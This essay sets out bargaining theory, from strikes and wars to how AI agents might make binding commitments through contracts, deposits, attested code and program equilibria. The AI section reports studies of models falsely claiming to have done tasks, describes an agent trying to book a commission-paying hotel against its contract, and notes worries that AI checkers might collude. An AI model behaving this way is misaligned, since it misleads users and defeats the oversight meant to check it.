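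Fairness is probably the most realistic source of stubbornness. Calabuig and Olcina mention unions that care about fairness, inequality or political goals as well as pay. Many people turn down a share they think insulting, even when refusing costs them money. The model requires stubborn types with incompatible demands, and these exist where people hold different ideas of fairness, as in Roth's lottery-ticket experiments. If everyone thought an equal split was fair, two such people would agree.

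A software agent could hold firm simply because of its instructions. A company can tell its purchasing agent to refuse any price above a fixed figure, and the agent may then do so whatever the seller says. Sellers who knew that a few buyers did this would have reason to take every firm refusal more seriously, including refusals by agents that could pay much more.

### Whether a reputation carries over

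In Abreu and Gul's model, a bargainer earns a reputation and uses it within a single dispute. A reputation helps the chain store, or a union that strikes one employer to impress the others, only if later opponents hear about the earlier fight, know how it ended, and believe that it revealed something lasting about the side that held out.

If a strike costs a union 10 and a tough reputation would add 2 to each later settlement, the strike pays only if it influences more than five of them. If only half of the later employers conclude that the union is tough, it needs more than ten later settlements. A large union that bargains with many employers may have that many ahead of it, but for a union with one plant and a contract every three years, the strike almost certainly isn't worthwhile unless its members care a great deal about what happens decades from now.

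Repeated dealings also weaken the theory's predictions. Abreu and Gul point out that a bargaining game can end as soon as one side concedes. In a continuing relationship, the parties still affect each other after both have shown that they are ordinary. They can punish each other for earlier behaviour, so many outcomes are possible. Calabuig and Olcina can therefore put bounds on strikes and wages but can't predict either.

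Many AI agents may run on the same model, so an opponent that sees one hold out learns something about the rest. A reputation would then carry over from one negotiation to another much more easily than it does between two union branches. But if each agent's limits come from its own principal's instructions, the opponent may have learned only about that principal. An agent with a bad reputation might also be able to return under a new name.

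One well-known strike did affect negotiations between parties who had no part in it. In 1981 the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization struck for better pay and conditions, although federal employees could not legally strike. President Reagan publicly fired those who refused to return and hired replacements. Soon afterwards, according to Chun and colleagues, many other American employers tried to break unions. Those employers had not built reputations of their own, but they had probably learned that the government would not stand in their way and that strikers were easier to replace than they had thought.

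## Strikes without hidden information

Nearly every explanation so far depends on someone being uncertain, whether about the firm's profits, the members' votes or an opponent's stubbornness. But some strikes and wars could happen even if each side knew everything the other knew.

### Deals that a side would later break

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would gain from promising to leave each other alone, but neither can trust the other's promise without a sheriff to enforce it. Repeated dealings often make promises believable, but they don't help here because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

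This is an enforcement problem, though most of the literature calls it a "commitment problem", a term that is easy to confuse with commitment tactics. A bargainer uses a commitment tactic to bind itself to refuse certain deals, whereas the gunslingers want to bind themselves to keep a deal and can't. An AI agent that could bind itself reliably would find it easier to make trustworthy promises, but also to lock itself into a demand.

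Suppose two sides are dividing 100. Each would lose 15 by fighting, and the winner would get the whole 100. If whoever attacks first wins 60 per cent of the time, attacking first brings 45 on average, so any division that gives each side at least 45 gives neither a reason to attack. If the first attacker wins 70 per cent of the time, attacking first brings 55. No division of 100 gives both sides 55, so at least one side will have a reason to attack. Yet both would prefer an enforced equal split to a fight they started at the same moment, which would leave each with 35 on average.

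Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. More plausibly, such advantages narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other causes of breakdown more dangerous.

Shifts in power over time seem to matter more. Suppose a firm and a union will share a surplus of 100 a year for ten years. Either can force an all-out strike at any time. A strike destroys a tenth of the remaining surplus and gives the rest to the winner. The union has a 70 per cent chance of winning a strike this year. Next year the firm will open a second plant, which will reduce the union's chance to 20 per cent from then on.

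An immediate strike is worth 630 to the union on average and 270 to the firm. Both would do better under a ten-year deal that gave the union 65 a year and the firm 35. But once the new plant opens, the firm could expect 72 a year from a strike, so it would no longer accept 35. After the first year, the union can count on no more than 28 a year. Even if the firm gave it the whole 100 in the first year, the union would get at most 352 over the ten years. That is less than it expects from an immediate strike, so it strikes now. Fearon makes a similar point about declining states, which may attack because they fear the peace they will have to accept later, even if they don't fear being attacked.

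In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) derives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. The shift in power must be larger than the surplus a deal would save. In the example, one year's delay raises what the firm could get by fighting from 270 to 648, while a deal would save only 100. First-strike advantages fit the same condition, because a side that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

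Firms and unions have an advantage over states here because courts can enforce their contracts. But those contracts usually last only a few years, and the firm in the example would have to bind itself for ten.

A deal can shift power. A state that gives up a mountain pass is weaker in the next round of talks, and so is a union that lets the firm move work to a plant where the union has no members. Powell reports that Fearon later showed that a series of such concessions need not lead to war if each changes the balance only slightly. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a single concession makes war certain only if it shifts the chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points.

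Some disputes seem to have no middle ground, such as whether a firm will recognise a union at all. Fearon notes that the parties could still take turns or draw lots. A lottery could give each side the same chance of winning as it would have in a strike, without the strike's costs. Powell treats these disputes as enforcement problems too, because the loser of the draw could still choose to fight.

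The best evidence that enforcement matters comes from long wars. Fighting should gradually reveal whatever the sides were hiding, and Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years both sides in a civil war usually understand each other's strength and resolve. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. The argument is much weaker for strikes, because many end within a month, when the two sides could easily still be learning about each other.

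### When a truce costs more than a strike

An enforcement problem can also cause a strike when neither side expects to grow weaker. Suppose a firm and a union share 100 a year equally under a truce, but each spends 10 a year staying ready for a strike and keeps only 40. The firm builds up inventories, and the union runs campaigns to keep its members united. Both would gain if both stopped, but neither can easily check whether the other has, and a side that stopped alone would probably lose the next strike.

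Now suppose an all-out strike would settle for good which side is stronger. It would cost 60 this year, including the year's spending on readiness, and leave each side with 20. From next year on, the winner would take the full 100 every year and no longer need to prepare. If the odds are even, each side can expect 50 a year. Compared with the 40 a year it would get without a strike, each side therefore loses 20 this year and expects to gain 10 in every later year.

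If each year counts for δ times as much as the one before, the truce is worth 40/(1 − δ) to each side, and the strike is worth

20 + 50δ/(1 − δ).

The strike is worth more than the truce if δ is above two-thirds. When δ is 0.5, the truce is worth 80 and the strike 70. When δ is 0.9, the truce is worth 400 and the strike 470.

In this example, patience makes a strike more likely because all the gains come later, although it usually helps people cooperate because they have more to lose if cooperation ends. Chun and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a model where the bargaining ends for good only if the union is defeated. If the union wins, it has to bargain again the next year. With the costs in the example, their formula gives a threshold for δ of 0.8 when the union has an even chance of winning, and about 0.71 when it has one chance in five. A weak union is therefore more likely to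 face a strike, since the firm has a better chance of getting rid of it.

President Eisenhower made a similar comparison in 1953. Powell quotes a letter in which Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or produce some form of dictatorship.

A threshold of two-thirds is low, since a side would prefer the truce only if it cared at least a third less about next year than about this year. On these numbers, almost every firm and union should fight. Most don't, probably because a strike over wages rarely settles anything permanently. If the losing side recovered within two years, even the most patient side would gain nothing from the strike. The model is much more convincing for disputes that threaten the union's existence than for ordinary pay talks like Boeing's.

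### Strikes that both sides expect

In Rubinstein's model, fully informed bargainers settle immediately. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1989) adds a union that can choose, whenever an offer fails, to strike for that period or keep working at the old wage. With this choice, the model has many equilibria, and in some of them the union strikes for several periods before the two sides agree.

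Suppose the firm and its workers produce 100 a week, the old wage is 40, and each week counts for a tenth less than the week before. Either of two expectations about strikes can turn out to be correct. If both sides expect the union never to strike, the firm has no reason to pay more than 40. If both expect the union to strike whenever the firm rejects a union offer, the firm will pay about 72 when the union makes the offer and about 68 when the firm does.

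These two outcomes can sustain a strike that helps nobody. Suppose both sides expect a three-week strike followed by a wage of 56. If the union calls off the strike early, both sides conclude that it will not strike again, and the wage stays at 40. If the firm makes a new offer early, both conclude that it will give way under pressure, and it has to pay a wage of about 68.

For the union, a wage of 56 that starts in three weeks is worth about as much as 41 from today, so it keeps striking. The firm also waits, because the 44 a week it will keep after the strike is worth about 32.1 from today, while settling now at 68.4 would leave it with 31.6. Both would much prefer a wage of 56 from the first day, but whichever side proposed it would bring about its own worst outcome.

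The logic is sound, but it doesn't explain why the two sides would expect a strike. Powell considers such explanations weak when a better equilibrium is available and no theory explains why the parties would fail to reach it. Chun and colleagues also find the strategies hard to justify in practice. Their clearest lesson from the model is that the maximum length of a strike increases as the old wage falls and the firm becomes more profitable. Cramton and Tracy's theory of private information also predicts more strikes when the old wage is low, so evidence of that pattern would not favour either theory.

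### Mistakes and what they cost

Hicks blamed most strikes on faulty negotiation. Pantsios and Polachek (2017), in *How Asymmetrically Increasing Joint Strike Costs Need Not Lead to Fewer Strikes*, show how errors about Hicks's two curves can block a deal. Suppose the true curves cross at a wage of 50. The firm overestimates how much a strike would hurt the workers and offers no more than 46. The union makes the same mistake about the firm and accepts no less than 54. Both would have signed at 50 if they had known the true curves.

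Melvin Reder and George Neumann, and separately John Kennan, proposed the theories that treat such mistakes as predictable in 1980. Economists call them the joint-cost theory, because strikes should be rarer where the total cost is higher, whichever side bears it. If a strike would hurt mainly the firm, the firm can make a more generous offer to avoid it.

Tests of the theory have given mixed results. According to Pantsios and Polachek, Reder and Neumann found more strikes in American industries with more variable inventories, and took that variability as a sign that firms could easily make up lost production. A similar study of Canadian manufacturing between 1962 and 1982 found no significant relationship. A laboratory experiment gave the theory moderate support.

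Reviewers disagree about what the theory predicts over the business cycle. Strikes are more common in booms. Chun and colleagues say the theory predicts this, while Pantsios and Polachek say it gets this wrong. A boom makes lost production more expensive but also makes temporary work easier for strikers to find, so the total cost of a strike could rise or fall.

Pantsios and Polachek also question the theory's central prediction. In their model, a side facing higher strike costs gives way more often, but this gives its opponent more reason to hold out. If the second effect is large enough, higher costs make strikes more common.

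### Biased ideas of fairness

Two sides can also read the same facts differently. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had 21 pairs of business students negotiate a wage for a small steel company. Both members of each pair read the same five-page case, then exchanged written offers. If they didn't agree within two days, a costly strike began. Their course grades depended on how well they did compared with others in the same role.

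Before bargaining, each student privately wrote down the wage that a neutral outsider would consider fair. Those playing the union gave $10.61 on average, and those playing management gave $10.46. Strikes lasted 7.4 days on average, and a wider gap between a pair's two estimates strongly predicted a longer strike.

Under the rules of the exercise, the 15 cents between these averages was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to the company. A seven-day strike cost the union $595,000 and the company $1,435,000. A typical strike therefore cost the two sides together much more than the difference between their ideas of a fair wage.

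A link between bias and delay does not prove that bias causes delay, since a stubborn person might both name an extreme figure and refuse to compromise. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 experiment designed to test whether bias is the cause. Pairs negotiated over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. Some learned their roles before reading the evidence, and others only afterwards. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues concluded that the bias does cause failures to settle.

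Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff then tried to remove it. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), they gave 49 pairs of students the same 27 pages of evidence about the accident. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, or else had to accept a judge's award, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay. About half the pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
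|---|---|---|
| Average gap between predictions of the judge's award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine of 26 pairs failed to settle without the list, compared with one of 23 with it, which is a large effect but from a small sample. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

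Optimism about the judge does not fully explain the failures to settle. Among pairs that never settled, the motorcyclist's prediction of the award exceeded the driver's by $41,800 on average. Going to the judge cost the two sides $50,000 in fees, which was more than that gap, so on average these pairs should still have preferred to settle early. Thompson and Loewenstein's explanation is that people will pay to avoid terms they consider unfair.

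Experienced negotiators show a similar pattern. For *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to theirs. The unions listed districts with higher salaries than those the boards listed, and strikes were more common where the gap between the two lists was larger. Autor cautions that this was not an experiment and that the answers may have been strategic. A union preparing to strike has good reason to name well-paid districts, whether or not it believes they are comparable.

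### Telling error from private information

In most strikes, outsiders see only that the union made a high demand, the firm refused, and the two sides eventually settled for less. That pattern could arise because the union couldn't see the firm's profits or because it had convinced itself it deserved more.

Researchers could distinguish bias from a lack of information if they had honest estimates from many negotiations. A union that only lacks information should overestimate the firm's profits about as often as it underestimates them, while a biased union should usually overestimate them. But negotiators seldom publish honest estimates. Studying only strikes would also mislead researchers, because even an unbiased union is more likely to strike when its estimate is too high.

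Indirect measures of hidden information don't settle whether it causes strikes. Chun and colleagues describe research that uses swings in a company's share price to measure how uncertain the union is about the company's profits. Companies with larger swings had more strikes in the United States in the 1970s, but the link disappeared in the 1980s, and a study of Japanese industries found the opposite relationship. Even a consistent link would be ambiguous, since unpredictable profits also leave more room for wishful thinking.

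Evidence from policy is just as hard to interpret. In Canada, strikes were less common where the law required the parties to go through conciliation first. The conciliators may have corrected mistakes or helped the sides share information, or the procedure may simply have made strikes slower to start and more expensive.

More information should help a union that lacks facts but may not help one that reads them selectively, so its effect could distinguish the two explanations. In Thompson and Loewenstein's second experiment, giving people more background about a dispute made their ideas of fairness more biased, and they remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side. A firm that opened its books might therefore give each side new arguments for the wage it already wanted.

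## What can bind an AI agent

An AI agent can announce that it will refuse anything below 60, but the other side has no more reason to believe this than if a person had said it. Schelling's requirements still apply. The other side must be able to see the commitment, and undoing it must be difficult or leave the agent worse off.

Commitments are harder to judge when software makes them, partly because a program's output is separate from what happens next. Suppose two robots can read each other's programs, and each must press one of two buttons. Knowing that the other program outputs "cooperate" is useless unless the other robot's arm is certain to carry out that output. Researchers call this a credibility gap. An agent also usually has a principal, who may be able to change its instructions, switch it off or send a second agent. A device that binds only the agent leaves the principal free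 to concede.

Leskelä's essay *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* reviewed the ways very advanced AI systems might bind themselves and found potentially serious drawbacks in all of them. Since then, developers have built or proposed simpler versions of these methods for ordinary commerce. The table compares the main options.

| Device | Can the principal undo it? | Can the other side check it? | Does it control what actually happens? |
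|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a third party | Yes, if the third party agrees | Only if it sees the contract | No, it only makes a breach costly |
| Deposit held by software | Not until the rules release it | Yes, if the records are public | No, it only makes a breach costly |
| Readable code or weights | Yes, by running something else | Short programs, but hardly large models | Only if the action must follow the output |
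| Third party that checks | Only if the third party allows it | Yes, if it trusts the third party | Only for deals that pass through the third party |
| Sub-agent with fixed instructions | Yes, by replacing it | Only if it can inspect the instructions | Only for that sub-agent |
| Human who must sign | Yes, by signing | Rarely | Yes, if no deal counts without a signature |
| Training | Yes, by retraining or shutting down | Hardly | No |

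Most recent work is meant to make agents keep their deals, which would reduce enforcement problems. But several of the same devices could also hold an agent to a demand.

### Contracts in the principal's name

An AI agent can't be a party to a contract, but it can make one for its principal. The law firm Ashurst reports that a January 2026 statement on English law treated AI as having no separate legal personality. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. Every US state except New York has adopted the uniform act this rule comes from, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents that make purchases can probably bind their users this way.

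UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can enact. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The user can't disown an action just because its outcome was unexpected. Under an optional article, however, the other side can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

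Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* says it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent agrees to something no human anticipated. However, SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that a legal taskforce found existing law largely able to deal with harm caused by AI.

A principal could use a contract the way Schelling's house buyer used a bet, by promising to pay a third party 50 if its agent ever settles below 60. As with the bet, the commitment is weak because the third party can release the principal from the promise. The agent's own deals may also be less binding than they look. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out terms that businesses could adopt without waiting for legislation. One version lets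 a user accept or reject an unexpected outcome if it gives prompt notice.

Suppose a buyer sets a limit of 50 and its agent agrees to pay 55. If the market price rises to 60 the next morning, the buyer can keep the deal, and if it falls to 50, the buyer can reject it. The seller is bound either way, so the buyer has a free option for as long as a rejection would still count as "prompt". Other versions in the draft are less generous to the buyer. But any right to disown a surprising action makes an agent's extreme commitments less believable, because a principal could most plausibly call those a surprise.

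Even a valid contract is of little use if nobody can find the party it binds. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe a "legal attribution gap", in which the technical protocols that agents use can show that a system had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. They propose a registry that would tie each agent to a legal person, and software that would check the agent's authority each time the agent acts. Without something like this, a court may eventually enforce the deal, but too slowly to affect a negotiation that takes seconds.

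### Deposits and smart contracts

A deposit works like the bonds in the earlier examples. Suppose an agent demands 60 and puts up a deposit of 50, which it forfeits if it accepts less. Accepting 40 would leave it with −10, which is worse than the 0 it would get without a deal, so it refuses.

A deposit of 50 isn't large enough to secure the full 60. An agent that accepted 51 would forfeit the deposit and be left with 1, which is better than nothing. If the two sides are dividing 100, an opponent who knows the size of the deposit can offer 51 and keep 49, instead of offering 60 and keeping 40. The deposit has to be at least 60 to rule out every offer below 60.

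Deposits tie up a lot of money. An agent that conducts 1,000 negotiations at once, with a deposit of 60 in each, would need 60,000 even if it never forfeited any of it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for deposits that guarantee good service, where a larger stake makes cheating less attractive but makes operating honestly more expensive. Deposits are still useful where agents have no lasting identity, because an agent can't recover a forfeited deposit by returning under a new name.

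A smart contract can hold the deposit and pay it out according to fixed rules. It is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. In an example from *The Agent Economy* (2026), one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment. When the second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, the program releases the money without anyone going to court.

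The same kind of program could destroy a deposit if an agent accepted less than 60. This would have one advantage over Schelling's bet, because if nobody receives the forfeited money, there is no third party to buy off.

But the program needs data on what the agent accepted. If the sale takes place on the same blockchain, the program can read the price there. Otherwise it needs an outside source of data, and the two sides could give that source a misleading price. For example, they could sign at 60 and have the agent rebate 20 elsewhere, leaving it with 40 and the other side with 60. Both would prefer this to no deal, so an opponent who expects the agent to accept it has little reason to take the deposit seriously.

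Much of the technology needed to bind an AI agent already exists. *Tempting the Agent* dates the first step to May 2025, when the x402 protocol began to let software pay for data and computing power over the web in digital currency. Later proposals for Ethereum, a large blockchain, added standards for agents' identity and reputation, and for holding payment until a job is done. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard under which a program holds an agent's fee until the agent completes the work. When the job involves handling a customer's money, the provider also posts collateral, and the customer can buy insurance. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time, but leaves their detailed design to later work.

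All of these deposits guarantee that an agent will do what it agreed to do. None is meant to stop it from accepting a low offer, though the same technology could be used for that.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, by Sun, Crapis and colleagues, notes that such devices already coordinate trading programs with between several million and several billion dollars at stake. It also warns about security, citing cases in which people profit by controlling the order of blockchain transactions. That order would matter if two agents were racing to commit. In the earlier example where commitment attempts succeeded nine times in ten, going first was worth 81 more than going second, so an agent would pay a lot to have its commitment recorded before its rival's.

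A deposit also works only if whoever makes the decision cares about losing it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, point out that giving an AI agent legal obligations would not by itself give it a reason to honour them. The same is true of putting money at stake. A badly trained agent might accept 40 and forfeit its principal's deposit of 50, which would then have failed as a commitment.

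### Code that the other side can inspect

If an agent's program is short enough to read, the other side can see what it will do. Program games, in which each player's program reads the other's before acting, rely on this. But most current agents run on large neural networks, and nobody can tell from reading the numbers in such a network how it will answer the next offer. Leskelä compares the problem to understanding the nematode worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons researchers have mapped but still largely don't understand. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, also doubt that agents can practically reveal their code. They train agents to decide when to commit to a joint plan, but their simulated environment then enforces the plan, so the paper doesn't address how to bind a real agent.

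The other side must also know that the program it has read is the one that is running. Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the computer and issue a signed statement identifying its exact code, a process called remote attestation. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, report that running a language model this way slows it by less than 7 per cent on recent Nvidia chips. Researchers have broken into such hardware, for example by analysing the timing of its memory use, so the signed statement is strong evidence but not certain proof.

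Attestation can prove which model is running, but not what the model will do. A more practical approach is to route the agent's actions through a small, readable program, without having to interpret the model. Ciliberto and colleagues call their program the Airlock. Before the agent can make a payment or a booking, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

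In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, must choose hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send a passport only to the consulate. It tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission, but the booking doesn't go through because the agent can't prove that it satisfies the contract. The Airlock also holds a €300 fee, which it releases to the agency only when the agent proves that it has booked every night and obtained the visa. The family can't withhold the fee after that.

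This considerably narrows the credibility gap, because the check applies to what the agent does and not just to what it says. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold even if the agent is malicious. Both sides must still trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. So far the method covers one agent under one contract.

A principal could use the same method to hold a selling agent to a minimum price of 60. The model might accept an offer of 59, but the Airlock would block the sale. The principal might still sell for 40 through another agent outside the Airlock. To prevent that, the Airlock would need to hold the item, which is possible for a digital asset or a sum of money but not for next year's labour.

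### Third parties that check

If neither of two agents can tell whether the other means to keep its word, both might still trust a third party that can. Leskelä imagines a central system that would make this judgment, using far more computing power than the agents have. Running such a system might cost more than the extra deals were worth. A cheaper possibility is a chain of trust, in which A and C can't assess each other but deal through B, which both can assess.

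Ordinary marketplaces already come close to binding an AI agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shared environments, where several organisations' agents follow agreed rules, from open ones with no central authority. A marketplace could record an agent's minimum price and block any sale below it, but no one has that power over both sides on the open internet.

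Common technical standards do not make an agent's commitments binding. More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets different companies' agents exchange messages, but it doesn't check whether an offer makes sense. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested a program that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. With two models and 30 trials per condition, agents that followed a structured procedure always reached agreement, compared with about 97 and 93 per cent of the time in free conversation. These high rates left little room for improvement, and the study didn't test commitment. A similar program could refuse to deliver an acceptance below a registered minimum, but the two agents could still negotiate through another channel.

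Leskelä points out that checking another agent's intentions takes effort, and that the target of a threat has good reason not to make that effort. A kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable promise to kill the hostages. Devices that need the other side's help should therefore suit mutual agreements better than extortion. But a public deposit needs very little help, since the other side only has to look at the ledger. Crude devices like this may be the easiest way for an agent to commit to a demand, even though they are too simple for most complex deals.

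### Sub-agents and human approval

A principal can also bind itself by sending an agent that can't concede. Leskelä doubts that this helps if the agent is as hard to understand as its principal. But a purchasing agent with a fixed price limit doesn't have to be hard to understand, as long as the other side can verify the limit and the principal can't change it in time.

Developers have built tools to enforce such limits, mainly for safety. *AESP* (2026) describes a system that uses cryptography to hold agents to spending rules set by a human. If the rules don't permit an action, the agent must refer it to the human. Reid and colleagues describe similar checkpoints in the software that runs an agent. Under such a system, an agent with a limit of 60 can honestly refuse 65, much as a union negotiator can refuse terms that the members would vote down.

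The agent's position is usually weaker than the union negotiator's, though. A union needs days to organise a vote of thousands of people, while a single principal may be able to approve an exception in a minute, so the other side can ask the agent to check. The limit is much more binding when the principal can't respond. If the seller's offer expires at midnight and the buyer is asleep, the agent can't pay 65, and both principals may lose a deal they wanted.

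The other side also has to believe that the limit exists. Any agent can claim that its principal won't sign, even if no principal has to. Attestation or a marketplace could prove the limit, but would also reveal it. If a buyer would pay up to 80 and sets the limit there, a seller who sees the limit will ask for 80. A buyer who expects the seller to see it should set it at 60, the price it hopes to pay. The safety limit then becomes a commitment tactic, with the usual risk of breakdown if the seller can't accept 60.

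Disclosing a limit may also give it legal force. Under UNCITRAL's optional exception, a seller who knew that the buyer's agent could not go above 60 would find it hard to hold the buyer to a sale at 65. If the buyer had kept the limit secret, the sale would probably stand. The same applies to a requirement for human approval, since a contract isn't invalid just because no human reviewed it.

### Training and empty promises

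A developer could train an agent to always refuse any offer below 60, or to always keep its word. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that training can make an agent more likely to comply but can't guarantee that it will. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a user can defeat a commitment trained into a model's weights by shutting the agent down.

The same work proposes tools for reversing an agent's actions after a malfunction or a hijacking. These tools would protect users, but they could make commitments less believable, because a principal who regretted a commitment might get it reversed by blaming a malfunction.

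A trained disposition is also hard to demonstrate, since the other side sees mostly what the agent writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, show how unreliable an agent's written promises may be. They gave language models 293 requests to do something later, such as send a reminder the next morning, and checked whether each model had any means of doing what it promised.

Four small open-weight models with no tools and no description of their situation failed in 45.9 per cent of replies. They promised something they couldn't do in 37.2 per cent and falsely claimed to have done something in another 8.7 per cent. The automated checker sometimes mistook an honest reply for an empty promise, but the failure rate was still at least 31.5 per cent after removing every such disagreement between the checker and human reviewers. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only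 4.4 per cent of replies. Its rate was low mostly because it said that it couldn't help.

Giving the small models a scheduling tool reduced failures to 14.8 per cent, but in some replies they promised a reminder without using the tool. Telling them plainly what they could and couldn't do cut failures to 25 per cent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had the scheduler. Rewriting the faulty replies worked better and removed the false promises, but it didn't make the models schedule anything.

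The models were answering users rather than bargaining, and they had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Even so, a small model that writes "I have locked 60 in a deposit" may not have locked anything, and one that promises to withdraw its offer at noon may not be running then. The other side can check the ledger for the deposit but has no comparable way to check the promise to withdraw.

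## Commitments that depend on the other side's

Most of the commitments described so far fix a single demand. A conditional commitment sets the demand according to what the other side has committed to. The earlier commitment to demand 50 from a committed opponent and 99 from any other is an example. Two agents that both used it would each demand 50, so their demands would be compatible. But against an opponent that had already locked in 99, an agent using it would still demand 50 and get nothing. The agent could avoid this by committing to accept whatever a committed opponent left, but then every opponent would have reason to lock in 99.

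### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study conditional commitments through program games, in which each player's program can read the other's. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004) developed it into a formal theory in *Program Equilibrium*.

In Tennenholtz's example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two computer owners each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Suppose each gains 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that owner gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1.

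Now suppose both owners submit the same program, which shares if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. The programs match, so both share and each owner gets 3. An owner who submitted anything else would meet a refusal and get at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so they cooperate without needing a court, a deposit or any future dealings. (Something must still guarantee that the owners' computers do what the programs decide.)

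Matching text is a fragile test, because one extra blank line would stop the programs from cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program to predict its action, so harmless differences in wording don't matter. Two such programs could simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that occasionally cooperates without simulating its opponent, which eventually ends the chain of simulations.

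Programs can also rely on proofs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe a program that cooperates only if it can find a proof, below a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When the program meets a copy of itself, both copies find the proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though the reasoning looks circular. In the paper's own experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs sustained more cooperation when they could learn more about each other. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work might collude in the same way.

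### Why the price stays open

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both owners would agree to share and only need a way to rely on each other. A buyer and a seller who must divide 100 both want a deal but prefer different ones.

Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. When two players divide 100, either can hold the other to zero by demanding everything. So every division is possible in equilibrium, from 99 and 1 to 1 and 99, as in the Nash demand game.

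The matching test can even cause a breakdown. Suppose the seller submits a program that gives the seller 60 and the buyer 40 if the two programs match, and otherwise demands all 100. The buyer submits a similar program that gives the buyer 60 and the seller 40. The texts differ, so both programs demand 100 and there is no deal. Either side would have done better by submitting the other's program.

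### Ways to avoid a clash

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, extends program games to agents that choose when to commit and what to learn beforehand. The model divides a negotiation into two stages, before and after each agent knows which program the other has chosen. In the second stage, the programs announce their demands and what they will do if there is no deal. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource. Otherwise, each follows its fallback plan, such as walking away or fighting.

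An agent makes most of its strategic choices before that moment. It can bind itself partly or fully, spend longer thinking, or develop better ways to commit. It can also open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments. Closing them is appealing for the same reason as being unreachable by mail in Schelling's example.

DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) assumes that commitments are fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time, which leaves out reputation. These assumptions remove most of the usual causes of breakdown. DiGiovanni then examines three ways the agents might try to guarantee compatible demands and argues that each can still fail.

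An agent can make sure it never asks for too much by looking at the other side's commitment before making its own. For example, a buyer's agent could read the seller's program on a server that both sides trust, and then choose its own program. But an agent that looks probably does so in order to adjust its demand, and the seller can take advantage of that. The seller's program could demand 50 from an agent that committed without looking and 80 from one that looked.

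Looking then guarantees the buyer 20. Committing to 50 without looking brings 50 if the seller's program demands 50 or less, and nothing if it demands more. So the buyer should commit without looking if it thinks the chance of a compatible demand is above 40 per cent. Even if the seller's program can't detect whether the buyer has looked, the seller may be able to monitor the server and lock in a high demand after the buyer visits.

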